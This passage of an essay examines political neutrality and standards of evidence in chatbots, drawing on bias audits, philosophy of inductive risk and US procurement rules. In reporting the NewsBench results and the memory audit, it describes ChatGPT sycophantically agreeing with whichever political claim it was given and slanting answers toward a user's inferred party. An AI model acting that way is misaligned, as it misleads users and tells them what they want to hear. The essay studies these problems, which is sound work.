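| Uniform neutrality | The model answers everyone alike | Yes, if everyone gets the same falsehood |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares their politics | Yes, for users whose side believes it |
| System transparency | The developer discloses the model's overall slant | Yes |
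| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different views are available | Yes, in some of the models |

Fisher and colleagues warn that pluralism can turn into "both-sidesism", in which a weak view appears as credible as a strong one. They also warn that the quality of information may differ between political sides, so neutrality could require a model to include misinformation. They suggest a decision tree for choosing a technique, which works for easy questions such as "Where can I vote?" but, as they admit, has trouble with "Is climate change caused by human activity?" The climate question is difficult because it is controversial among the public but settled among scientists. Sorting claims by type before measuring controversy would help, because this question is factual and the evidence is strong enough for a direct answer.

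### Equal approval

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposed that a chatbot should answer controversial questions in the way that gets the highest level of approval that both sides give equally. People approve of an answer if they think it fairly includes their view among others, whether or not they agree with it. The idea comes from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which aims for articles that the main parties to a dispute would accept as accurate accounts of their views. Stray prefers this to training a model never to change anyone's mind, because such a model would have to hide good arguments from users.

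Stray, Yang and colleagues turned the proposal into a large study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026). For two groups with approval scores *s*₁ and *s*₂, they first discard any answer if another scores higher with one group and no lower with the other. From the remaining answers, which form the Pareto frontier, they choose the one with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. The first step matters because an answer that everybody hates would have a gap of zero.

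The study used 20 US policy issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue, the researchers turned Reddit posts into ten questions that ranged from neutral to strongly for or against. Five models answered all 200 questions in their normal way. For each question, one of the models, GPT 5.4, also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph from each, which brought the total to 1,600 answers. Then 7,434 Americans each gave their position on four issues and rated one answer per issue on seven statements, without knowing which model had written it. This produced 208,152 ratings.

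The main results measure agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response". A score of 0 means strong disagreement, 0.5 is neutral, 0.75 means "agree" and 1 means strong agreement.

| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
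| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, normal | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, normal | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, normal | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, normal | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, normal | 0.60 | 0.61 |

A small gap in approval between the two sides isn't enough. Grok's normal answers were almost equally popular with both sides, but on 19 of the 20 issues another answer did better with one side without doing worse with the other. Among answers that couldn't be improved on in this way, the balanced answer had the smallest gap on 12 issues. On average, people's approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% lower than their approval of an answer that took their own side, but the drop was much larger on some issues, such as 26% for conservatives on abortion. One participant who disliked a balanced answer wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

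This is good evidence that people who disagree about values can approve of the same answer. It doesn't show whether the same holds for factual disputes, because Stray and colleagues deliberately chose issues that depend on values. They would ask whether people favour carbon taxes, for instance, but not whether the climate is changing. They concede that "approval is not synonymous with truth" but expect their standard to favour accurate answers, since each side will object when the other side's case is misleading. They leave testing that prediction for future work.

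A rule that picks the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' scores can pick a false one. Suppose the question is whether a city's rent control increased the supply of housing, and good studies agree that it reduced supply. With invented scores, an accurate answer might get 0.8 from opponents of rent control and 0.4 from supporters, while one that says "the research is evenly split" gets 0.6 from both. Neither answer scores higher with both groups, so both are on the frontier, and the rule picks the false one because its gap is zero.

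A falsehood that both sides believe would win even more approval, because neither side would object to it. For years, polls found that Americans on average thought foreign aid took up about a quarter of the federal budget, when the real figure was about 1%. An answer that repeated the popular figure could have won high and equal approval from both sides.

Stray's original article uses the flat earth as an example of how a chatbot should handle facts. Stray argues that it needn't hedge when most people ask about the earth's shape, but should include the best flat-earth arguments for a user who believes them, and for everyone if an important policy came to depend on the question. By this standard, an answer should include a view when many people hold it or when it affects many people. Stray hopes that bad arguments will then "fail on the merits". Koehler's experiments suggest that the answer's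 layout matters, because a reader who sees one argument from each side may conclude that the experts are divided.

Complaints from both sides are no better a guide to accuracy. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites a 2018 British survey in which 22% of people said the BBC had a left-wing bias and 18% said it had a right-wing one. Half of right-wing respondents saw a left-wing bias, and 41% of left-wing respondents saw a right-wing one. People were largely reporting how far the BBC was from their own views, which doesn't show whether it had the facts right.

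### Training for consistency

Phan and colleagues look for slants that are hard to see in a single answer. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and offered criticisms of particular laws, movements and interpretations. Either answer could be defended on its own. They test a model by asking it to argue for and against each subject in 50 pairs. The subjects in each pair have similar roles on opposite sides of US politics, such as socialism and capitalism or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan.

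An AI judge then gives two scores. Sentiment consistency measures whether the model treats both subjects in the same tone. To score it, the judge looks for 38 techniques, such as selective caveats and loaded wording. Helpfulness consistency measures whether each answer does what the user asked. The helpfulness score is included because a model could get a high sentiment score by replying to everything with "this is a complex issue with many perspectives". The sentiment score detects the opposite problem, in which a model enthusiastically adopts whatever slant the request has.

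Sentiment consistency and helpfulness can conflict. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, sentiment consistency rose and helpfulness fell by about the same amount. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for sentiment consistency and 76.3% for helpfulness. Grok 4.1 Fast did best among the existing models, with 47.4% and 87.6%.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba, on about 500 prompts for each goal. For the sentiment prompts, a judge compared Qwen's answers with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example on the same topic and gave the highest reward to answers midway between them. The training program multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so a perfectly balanced but empty answer earned very little. Qwen's sentiment score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%, both the highest of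 any model compared. It also scored 98% on Anthropic's pairs, up from 82%.

That is an impressive result for so little training. The method solves the problem of empty answers but not false ones, because neither score measures accuracy directly. If one example attributes nearly all recent warming to human activity and the other attributes hardly any, the training rewards an answer in between, which is false. Phan and colleagues say their method targets only the contested gap between the two sides and leaves consensus positions alone, but someone has to decide where consensus ends, as with the companies' rules.

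Comparing paired answers also makes sense only if both subjects deserve similar treatment. Suppose a test pairs two governors from opposing parties, one of whom went to prison for taking bribes. A model asked to criticise each governor should mention the conviction in one answer and has nothing comparable to include in the other. A judge looking for equal harshness may count this difference as bias, and training on the judge's scores could teach the model to play down the bribery or exaggerate the other governor's faults. The auditor could pair politicians with similar records instead, but would first have to check those records.

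## Whose values may set the standard of evidence

If Rudner's argument holds at least for those who give advice, then someone's view of how bad each mistake would be helps determine when a chatbot drops the word "probably". That view could be the developer's, the public's, the user's or a government's. Philosophers who accept this have largely stopped asking whether values may influence judgements of evidence and now ask which influences are legitimate.

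Bennett Holman and Torsten Wilholt call this *The New Demarcation Problem* (2022), after the older problem of telling science from pseudoscience. Wilholt's *Bias and Values in Scientific Research* (2009) discusses research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics that mimics the hormone oestrogen. Some industry-funded researchers tested it on a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen, and found no harm. Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes (2005) counted the published animal studies of low doses, and reported that 94 of the 104 government-funded studies had found an effect, while none of the 11 industry-funded studies had.

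Most people would call the choice of rat illegitimate, but it is hard to say why once we accept that values may affect thresholds. A less sensitive rat produces fewer false alarms and more missed effects, and a company could claim that it considers false alarms worse. Holman and Wilholt compare several ways to separate legitimate from illegitimate uses of values. Some philosophers ask whether the values are good, some ask what role they play, and others ask whether scientists keep to the conventions of their field. Wilholt argued in 2009 that scientists rely on one another to follow shared standards, and that picking an insensitive rat to get a preferred result violates those standards. His argument is less useful for chatbots, because AI companies have no shared convention about when a model should hedge.

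### Douglas's rule

Douglas's *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) turns the distinction between direct and indirect roles for values into a rule. Values may help set the threshold of evidence, but they may never count as evidence themselves.

A determined answerer can seem to obey this rule while defeating its purpose. For example, an answerer who dislikes a carbon tax might think it 90% likely that the tax cut emissions, but demand 95% before saying so. When new studies raise the probability to 96%, the answerer demands 98%. When better studies raise it to 99%, the answerer demands 99.5%. The answerer estimates each probability honestly and never counts the dislike as evidence, but keeps raising the standard so that the claim never meets it.

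Raising the threshold for stating a claim is close to cheating. An answerer states a claim when its odds exceed those at the threshold, which are 1 to 1 for a threshold of 50% and 19 to 1 for 95%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 95% therefore changes what the answerer states in the same way as keeping it at 50% and dividing the claim's odds by 19. Dividing the odds by 19 is the correct response to evidence that is 19 times as likely to turn up if the claim is false as if it is true. Someone who sees only whether the answerer states this one claim can't tell whether it raised the threshold or invented such evidence.

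Douglas can reply that values in the indirect role should matter less as the evidence gets stronger, and must never take its place. The threshold formula supports this, because a new study of emissions doesn't change how bad a wrong assertion or a wrong silence would be. Raising the threshold from 95% to 98% after such a study amounts to claiming that a wrong assertion has gone from 19 times as bad as a wrong silence to 49 times as bad.

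The answerer could avoid that objection by demanding 99.9% from the start, but comparing its other claims can reveal this. If the same answerer flatly states that the tax raised fuel prices when that is 70% likely, and a mistake about prices would do as much harm as a mistake about emissions, then harm can't explain the difference in thresholds. So Douglas's rule works only if the answerer fixes the threshold before seeing the evidence and uses the same one for claims on either side when mistakes about them would be equally harmful.

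Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk*, is less worried about values in this role because he thinks they raise the standards for objectivity instead of lowering them. That seems right for a chemist who runs extra tests because people will drink the water, but it doesn't cover an answerer who is stricter with only one side. One of Hoyningen-Huene's examples shows why. If 100 people riot at a demonstration of 10,000, a report that describes the rioters at length and hardly mentions anyone else is not objective, even if every sentence is true. An answerer who demands very strong evidence for one side's claims misleads people in the same way, by leaving out truths.

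Even with the additions, the rule doesn't settle whose view of the harm should count. Two people can fix their thresholds in advance and treat both sides alike, and still disagree about how bad each mistake would be.

### Disclosing the values

Kevin Elliott argues in *A Tapestry of Values* (2017) that scientists should be open about the values that influence their work. He also wants those values to represent society's main ethical priorities, and he wants scientists to engage with the people affected. Elliott and Daniel McKaughan call the benefit of openness "backtracking", because a reader who knows which value judgement led to a conclusion can go back and see what would follow from a different one. Backtracking is the best argument for disclosure because it leaves the decision to the reader and doesn't require anyone to agree about values.

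The main objection is that most readers can't backtrack from a claim to the strength of the evidence behind it. Suppose a developer announces that its chatbot states health claims flatly once they are 90% likely. A user who needs 99% reads "these two drugs are safe together" and can't tell whether the probability was 91% or 99.9%. The user needs the probability itself. The developer may not know its model's thresholds if they are an accident of training.

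Disclosure may also reduce trust in the speaker. Elliott, Aaron McCright and two colleagues (2017) ran experiments in which people read about a fictional scientist studying bisphenol A, and found preliminary evidence that scientists who acknowledge their values may seem less credible. The effect depended on whether readers shared the scientist's values and whether the scientist's conclusion went against those values. This gives a company a reason to keep quiet about its values, though it doesn't justify hiding them.

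### Values with democratic support

S. Andrew Schroeder's *Democratic Values* (2021) proposes that scientists who must make value judgements on the public's behalf should generally use the public's values instead of their own. People can have good reason to accept a result that rests on values chosen through a fair process, even if they would have chosen differently, much as they accept a law they voted against. Unlike disclosure, this approach doesn't require readers to rework the result for themselves.

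But the public doesn't have a single set of values. If half the public weighs the two mistakes 1 to 1 and the other half 9 to 1, their thresholds for calling the herbal remedy safe are 50% and 90%. The remedy is 80% likely to be safe. Averaging the thresholds gives 70%, so the chatbot should call it safe. Averaging the ratios of harm gives 5 to 1, or a threshold of 83%, so the chatbot shouldn't. Both are fair ways to count everybody equally, and Schroeder's principle alone doesn't determine which one to use.

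The developer of a chatbot with users in a hundred countries also has no obvious public to consult. And a majority may care too little about mistakes that mostly hurt other people, such as overlooking a drug reaction found mainly in a small ethnic group. Schroeder's proposal works best for an institution that serves one public and answers to it, such as a national health agency deciding how its own chatbot should talk about vaccines.

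### One demanding standard for everyone

Stephen John points out in *Inductive Risk and the Contexts of Communication* (2015) that when scientists speak to the public, their listeners have different things at stake, so no single threshold can suit them all. Someone who hears a plain statement also can't easily find out whether the speaker's standard was high enough for their own purposes. John concludes that scientists should keep to a fixed and demanding standard in public. If three listeners need to be 50%, 90% and 99% sure, a speaker who waits for 99% says only things that all three can rely on.

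The drawback is that many people don't hear claims that would have been certain enough for them. The first two listeners, for example, could have used a claim that is 95% likely. Leaving something out can also mislead. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, leaving out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists didn't understand them well enough. The IPCC stated the omission, but a planner who took 59 centimetres as the worst case would have built too low.

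John's reason is much weaker for a chatbot. A newspaper prints one sentence for every reader, but a chatbot can ask each user what the answer is for. Suppose 100 users ask about the herbal remedy, and half of them have each of the same two thresholds. The expected costs are:

| Policy | Expected cost for 100 users |
|---|---|
| Tell everyone flatly that it's safe | 100 |
| Hedge for everyone | 80 |
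| Match the answer to each user's stakes | 50 |
| Guess each user's stakes at random | 90 |

John's approach recommends hedging for everyone here, which is the better of the two uniform policies. Matching the answer to each user's stakes is better still, but with these figures, only if the chatbot identifies the stakes correctly more than 62.5% of the time.

Most people don't explain why they are asking, so a demanding standard remains a sensible default, though a chatbot can depart from it when a user gives a reason. People also share answers, so a screenshot of "yes, it's safe", written for a novelist, may reach someone with high blood pressure who never sees the novelist's question, and John's argument then applies in full.

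### The user's own values

The remaining option is to let each user's values set the threshold. The best argument for this is that the user usually has to live with the result. If a patient would accept a 10% risk of error to avoid a month of pain, it isn't obvious why a developer's greater caution should prevail.

The main objection to using the asker's values is that other people may bear the risk. A landlord who asks whether a cracked balcony is safe may think a false reassurance no worse than an unnecessary repair bill, but the tenants could be hurt if the balcony fails. A chatbot that used the landlord's values would say "it's safe" when the probability of that was 80%. Another, more practical danger is that a chatbot trying to infer what users value will pick up their politics instead.

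The Algorithms+Elections Project, based at Princeton, measured how much ChatGPT does something like this in ordinary accounts. The 160 participants in its audit before the 2026 midterms lived in five states with competitive Senate races. They described their politics to the researchers, who didn't pass this on to ChatGPT. A browser extension put each question to the participant's account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, which weren't told which answers had used memory, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

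Asking twice in each setting matters because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing has changed. An answer with memory and one without differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers in the same setting did. The average shift towards the user's own party was 0.10 standard deviations. If that shift is the same size for both parties, a Democrat and a Republican who ask the same question get answers less than a fifth of a point apart on the seven-point scale.

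Individual answers sometimes moved much further. A Democrat in Michigan who asked whom to vote for, and cared most about protecting democracy, got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about the cost of prescription drugs got an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and one rated 0 with it on. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, and some large jumps would occur by chance.

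Both users had stated their main concern in the question, which was the same in both settings, so that concern can't explain the change. Memory may have added something relevant, such as a parent's expensive prescription, or only clues about the user's party, and the audit can't show which. But memory changed the slant most on news-related questions, where a user's values should matter least. For example, "What happened at Trump's Port Huron rally?" should get much the same answer whoever asks. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or in the sources cited, and think the slant comes from what the answers emphasise.

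The researchers published these preliminary results on November 9 and warn that the numbers may change as they refine the method and the data. The evidence that memory shifts answers towards the user's own party is statistically weaker (p < 0.05) than the evidence that it changes the slant at all (p < 0.001). The true effect of personalisation could be larger than the audit measured, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

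### Stakes and party

Adapting to a user's stakes is different from adapting to a user's party. Two farmers, one a Democrat and the other a Republican, ask whether a new tariff will raise fertiliser prices, because each has to decide this week whether to buy a year's supply. They stand to lose the same amount if the answer is wrong, so they should get the same answer with the same caveats. A student who asks the same question for a class discussion could get a simpler answer.

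If wrongly predicting that prices will rise would cost the farmers more than wrongly predicting that they won't, a chatbot that adapts to stakes may require more evidence before saying "prices will rise", but it applies that standard to both farmers. A chatbot that adapts to party requires less evidence for whichever conclusion each farmer's side prefers. Neither adaptation can justify changing the estimated probability that prices will rise.

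A chatbot that guesses from a user's party how they weigh mistakes will often be wrong, and the user won't know that it has guessed. Party may be somewhat informative, since a voter who distrusts regulators may sincerely think that a false alarm about a pesticide is worse than a missed danger. But plenty of that voter's fellow partisans have small children and think the opposite. If a user's view of the harm matters to the answer, the chatbot can ask for it in one sentence.

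### The US order on "woke AI"

The US government sets its own standard in the contracts under which it buys AI. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that tells federal agencies to buy only large language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The first is truth-seeking. Models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must also "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and indicate uncertainty where "reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second is ideological neutrality. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order's example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or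 ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless users ask for them or can readily find out about them.

That exception is close to Elliott's proposal, because a vendor can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The White House budget office (OMB) kept this emphasis on documents in its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025). Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable-use policy, a card describing the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They may ask for more, such as the results of paired-prompt tests on political topics. The guidance gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules, and it lapses after two years unless the office extends it.

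### Where the two principles conflict

The two principles often lead to the same judgment. The order's first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in the images it made. The images were historically wrong, and the order attributes them to training that put DEI ahead of accuracy, so the model broke both principles. The second example is a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. This is unequal treatment without any factual error.

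Evidence and official policy conflict when a finding supports an idea that officials regard as dogma. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that count as DEI when a model incorporates them. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to large companies. The reply rate was about two percentage points lower for applications with distinctively Black names than for those with distinctively white names. A truthful answer to "Do US employers discriminate by race?" should include findings like this one, but an official could mark the answer as ideological. A model can avoid part of the conflict by giving the figures and letting readers decide whether to call them "systemic racism", since that term makes the claim a mixed one.

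Neither the order nor the guidance defines "ideological dogma" or gives a threshold of evidence. Information is nearly always incomplete to some degree, so in practice the contracting agency decides how incomplete it must be before a model has to acknowledge uncertainty. The guidance directs agencies to make the relevant requirements material to payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor then pays for removing the model.

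The conflict is sharper in the contract clause issued in May 2026 with the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). The clause defines a neutral system as one that, by default, won't "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint." The president's order forbids manipulation and intentional encoding, so an accurate answer that happens to help one party doesn't violate it. But a pattern in the answers could be enough to violate the department's clause. For example, a model that correctly tells every user that vaccines don't cause autism systematically disfavours a viewpoint. The clause also requires accurate answers, but it doesn't rank the two duties.

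Contractors have to run bias tests on government-approved question sets. The Department of Energy can withhold payment or suspend parts of the system if it "reasonably determines" that a contractor has materially failed to comply and the contractor doesn't fix the problem. The clause doesn't yet apply to the department's management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories.

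### How the rules changed in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, rewrote its version twice. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), repeated both principles but left out the exception for judgements that users ask for or can easily see. It also let the government test models with benchmarks it didn't have to reveal. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, a law firm's account by Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), describes the neutrality rules as the one area that became stricter in the June draft. The final text dropped most of the neutrality rules, K. Sophie Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

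| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | Make "commercial efforts to ensure" that the system follows both principles | Ensure that it does | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Ban on favouring ideological dogma | Yes, with DEI as the example | Yes, without the example | Removed |
| Government's own tests | It need not reveal its benchmarks | It must reveal them only if it penalises a contractor for bias | It may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

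Supporters of the rules argue that the government is acting as a customer. Under the order, Washington should be hesitant to regulate private models but has a duty not to buy ones that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". Trump claimed public support at the signing, saying "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Schroeder's principle gives the supporters' argument some backing, since an elected government has a better claim than a software company to choose the values behind tools its own staff use. But that is a claim about values, and winning an election doesn't give anyone the authority to decide what the evidence shows.

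An industry coalition told the GSA that contractors who only operate someone else's model can't "guarantee model neutrality", as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Hickok (2026) finds the budget office's guidance too lax because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires little scrutiny of existing contracts.

Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026) reports both relief and worry about the final clause. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the cuts show "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supports testing models for bias but objects that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology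 sees less room for political misuse in the final clause than in the drafts, but thinks an administration with an agenda could still read "accuracy" and "objectivity" broadly enough to pressure a vendor.

That last worry is justified, because under the final clause the government keeps the right to test for ideological content and to suspend a model at any time. Outsiders can check whether officials treat both sides' claims alike if the officials publish their test questions and standard of evidence. If the tests are secret, a vendor who wants to keep the contract has to guess which true statements the current administration will count as ideological.

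The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing regulations, so a formal rulemaking still has to follow.

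## An audit that separates accuracy, standards of evidence and values

In May 2026 the startup Forum AI published *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), an audit that scores chatbots' accuracy separately from their neutrality. It tested four models, all with web search available, on 3,135 prompts about politics and current events. Nearly half of the prompts came from Reddit, social media and forums. Experts wrote roughly a quarter of them, often to provoke rare failures, and synthetic prompts filled the gaps.

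NewsBench gives each answer three scores. For factuality, an AI model splits the answer into separate claims, and an AI judge checks each one, searching the web if necessary. For source quality, a judge rates the kinds of source the answer cites and flags state-controlled outlets. For neutrality, the standard depends on the type of prompt. An answer may argue one side if the user asked for that side's case, but not if the user asked an open question. It should correct a false premise without overcorrecting, and be balanced if the question is about what ought to happen.

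This is better than applying one rule to every prompt, but it sorts the prompts rather than the claims in the answers. A reply to "Should the minimum wage be raised?" may contain a dozen factual claims and two value judgements, but the whole reply gets a single verdict on neutrality.

| Model | Answers with no false claim | Average share of claims that were false | Answers judged neutral | Direction of neutrality failures |
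|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 0.85% | 74.8% | 15.5 to 1 left |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 3.07% | 83.0% | 4.9 to 1 left |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.9% | 4.30% | 82.2% | 12.7 to 1 left |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.1% | 3.62% | 70.1% | 4.2 to 1 right |

### Lean and accuracy in four models

The results for these four models do not show that leaning left makes a model more accurate, or that accuracy makes it lean left. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model and had the strongest left lean among its failures, while Grok 4.3 had the lowest factual pass rate and leaned right, but the other two models don't fit this pattern. Claude's failures leaned left almost as heavily as GPT-5.5's, but its factual pass rate was only 1.8 points above Grok's. Gemini leaned left much less than Claude and was more accurate. Even if lean and accuracy were unrelated, the furthest-left of four models would be the most accurate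 and the furthest-right the least accurate one time in 12 by chance.

The models also differ in how they were trained, how they search and how much they write. Grok averaged 19 claims per answer, Claude 17, GPT-5.5 14 and Gemini 11. If 3% of a model's claims are false and its errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one error, and one with 20 claims has a 46% chance. Claude had a higher share of false claims than Grok.

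The lean ratio is even harder to interpret, because it counts only neutrality failures that had a clear direction. GPT-5.5 failed on about 790 prompts and had a ratio of 15.5 to 1. A model that failed on only 33, leaning left on 31 and right on two, would have the same ratio. The table implies that left-leaning failures made up at most 24% of GPT-5.5's answers, and right-leaning failures at most 24% of Grok's. The two models may therefore have given one-sided answers about equally often, although one ratio is nearly four times the other.

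A pair of prompts in Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* shows that sycophancy can also cause failures. One prompt said that voter ID laws protect democracy, and the other said that they threaten it. Grok took the right's position both times. ChatGPT agreed with whichever claim it was given, which is sycophancy rather than a fixed political lean. Claude and Gemini passed the test on both prompts.

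To find out whether a model's lean affects its accuracy, an auditor would have to compare its errors on claims where the truth favors the left with its errors on claims where the truth favors the right. NewsBench doesn't allow this comparison because it reports only one factual score per model. Its fact-checking judge also runs partly on GPT-5.5, one of the four models being tested, so the judge may miss mistakes that GPT-5.5 tends to make. The judge's web searches should reduce that risk, but nobody has measured how much remains.

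### How strict the fact-checkers were

The experts who set NewsBench's factual standard mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it. They count everything else as true, including ambiguous claims and matters of legitimate disagreement. This avoids accusing models unfairly, but it also prevents the factual score from detecting a double standard, because a probable claim counts as true whether the model states it flatly or hedges it.

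Even with this lenient rule, the experts often disagreed. Wilde and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is how often the raters disagreed, and *D*ₑ is how often they would have disagreed by chance, given how common each label was. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, if two fact-checkers each mark 80% of claims true, they would disagree on about 32% of claims by chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If they actually disagree on 20%, alpha is 1 − 20/32, or about 0.38.

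On NewsBench's test claims, alpha was 0.39 for facts, compared with 0.72 for neutrality and 0.65 for the direction of a lean. The companion methods paper, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), sets a target of at least 0.67. The lower agreement on facts than on neutrality seems odd, but part of the gap may come from how alpha works. About 20% of the factual test claims were unsupported, so an alpha of 0.39 means the experts disagreed on roughly one claim in five. If half the answers in the neutrality test were neutral, an alpha of 0.72 would mean they disagreed on about one in seven, which is not much lower.

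Wilde and colleagues found that most of the disagreement came from how strictly the experts applied the standard, not from different views of the facts. One claim, for example, was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts can read the same speeches and still disagree about whether they support "most". This is Rudner's problem of deciding how much evidence is enough. As with the AI companies' graders, a team that was stricter with one side would bring its own double standard into the audit.

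The AI judge was stricter than the experts. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had marked false and the experts had marked true, and found that in 60% of cases the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. Wilde and colleagues conclude that about 85% of all the judge's "false" verdicts are correct or defensible. But the written rule counts ambiguous claims as true, so some of the defensible verdicts break the rule.

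Outsiders can't check the neutrality scores in the same way, because the flowcharts that produce them are proprietary. Wilde and colleagues describe some of the rules, including one about an "asymmetric burden of proof", meaning a double standard. They also accept that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere. But a conservative who suspects that the flowcharts treat ordinary conservative wording as loaded cannot check. Campbell Brown, Forum AI's chief executive, says that AI companies are "essentially grading their own homework", according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). That is a good argument for outside audits, but it applies to the auditors too. Anthropic responded by asking to review the underlying data.

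Forum AI's headline figure, that 90% of answers about the midterms were flawed, also combines problems that the benchmark separates. An answer could count as flawed because it contained a factual error, had a partisan lean or cited a state-controlled outlet. According to The Star, nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error.

### Changing the evidence party by party

NewsBench leaves models to find their own evidence, so two answers may differ because the searches differed. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) supplied the evidence. It asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash about parties' positions before the 2025 German and Dutch elections, and gave the models a passage stating each position. It then removed the passage, rewrote it to make the position unclear, or added a second passage that contradicted it.

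Three AI judges answered yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it committed to a definite position. Fixed rules turned those answers into scores. For one score, a definite position passes only if the passage is clear. Peters and colleagues call this score "epistemic calibration", but it doesn't use stated probabilities, so it is closer to evidence-tracking. The other two scores cover faithfulness to the passage and impartial wording.

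In the German test, the average score was 97% with a clear passage, 86% with none, 85% with a vague one and 80% with contradictory ones. With a clear passage, the models treated the parties almost alike, scoring between 94% and 99% for each. The gaps between parties grew when the evidence was poor. With no passage, Qwen scored 28 points lower for the left-wing Die Linke than for the other parties, mainly because it answered from memory more often.

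Qwen seems to have had a lower threshold for making claims about Die Linke, since it had no passage for any party. It is less clear that the party's voters were worse off, because 79% of Qwen's answers from memory matched the party's position. Across both elections, Qwen may simply have learned more about some parties than others.

Replacing the parties' names with labels such as "Party A" changed some results even though the passages stayed the same. GPT-5.4 softened the parties' rhetoric less when the names were hidden. The far-right AfD's scores improved most. No humans checked the AI judges' verdicts, and the questions covered only what parties believe, not whether those beliefs are right. But the method of giving every party equally good evidence would also work for claims about policy.

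### A proposed audit

The following audit is a new proposal that combines parts of these tests with the methods described earlier. Nobody has run it, and all the figures in its minimum-wage example are invented. The auditor should:

1. Sample questions that people have really asked.
2. Extract the claims from each answer, together with any hedges.
3. Have raters of differing politics sort the claims, and report where they disagree.
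4. Score factual claims separately according to the side that the truth favours.
5. Estimate the threshold of evidence for each side's claims.
6. Check that the model attributes value judgements and states each view fairly.
7. Publish the results under several cost ratios.

Real questions matter because models adapt to whoever seems to be asking, and, as Törnberg and Schimmel found, a bare survey question suggests a researcher. Forum posts are a reasonable source, but people write them for other people. Chat histories from volunteers would be better. Suppose the auditor collects 2,000 political questions this way, and 40 are about the minimum wage. One is from a café owner who wants to know how many staff the business can afford at $15 an hour. Another is just "Should the minimum wage be raised?" The auditor asks each question several times in fresh conversations, and one model gives this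 answer to the second:

"Yes. The current minimum isn't a living wage. A $2 rise wouldn't cause job losses. Critics say it might push up restaurant prices. Nobody who works full-time should be poor."

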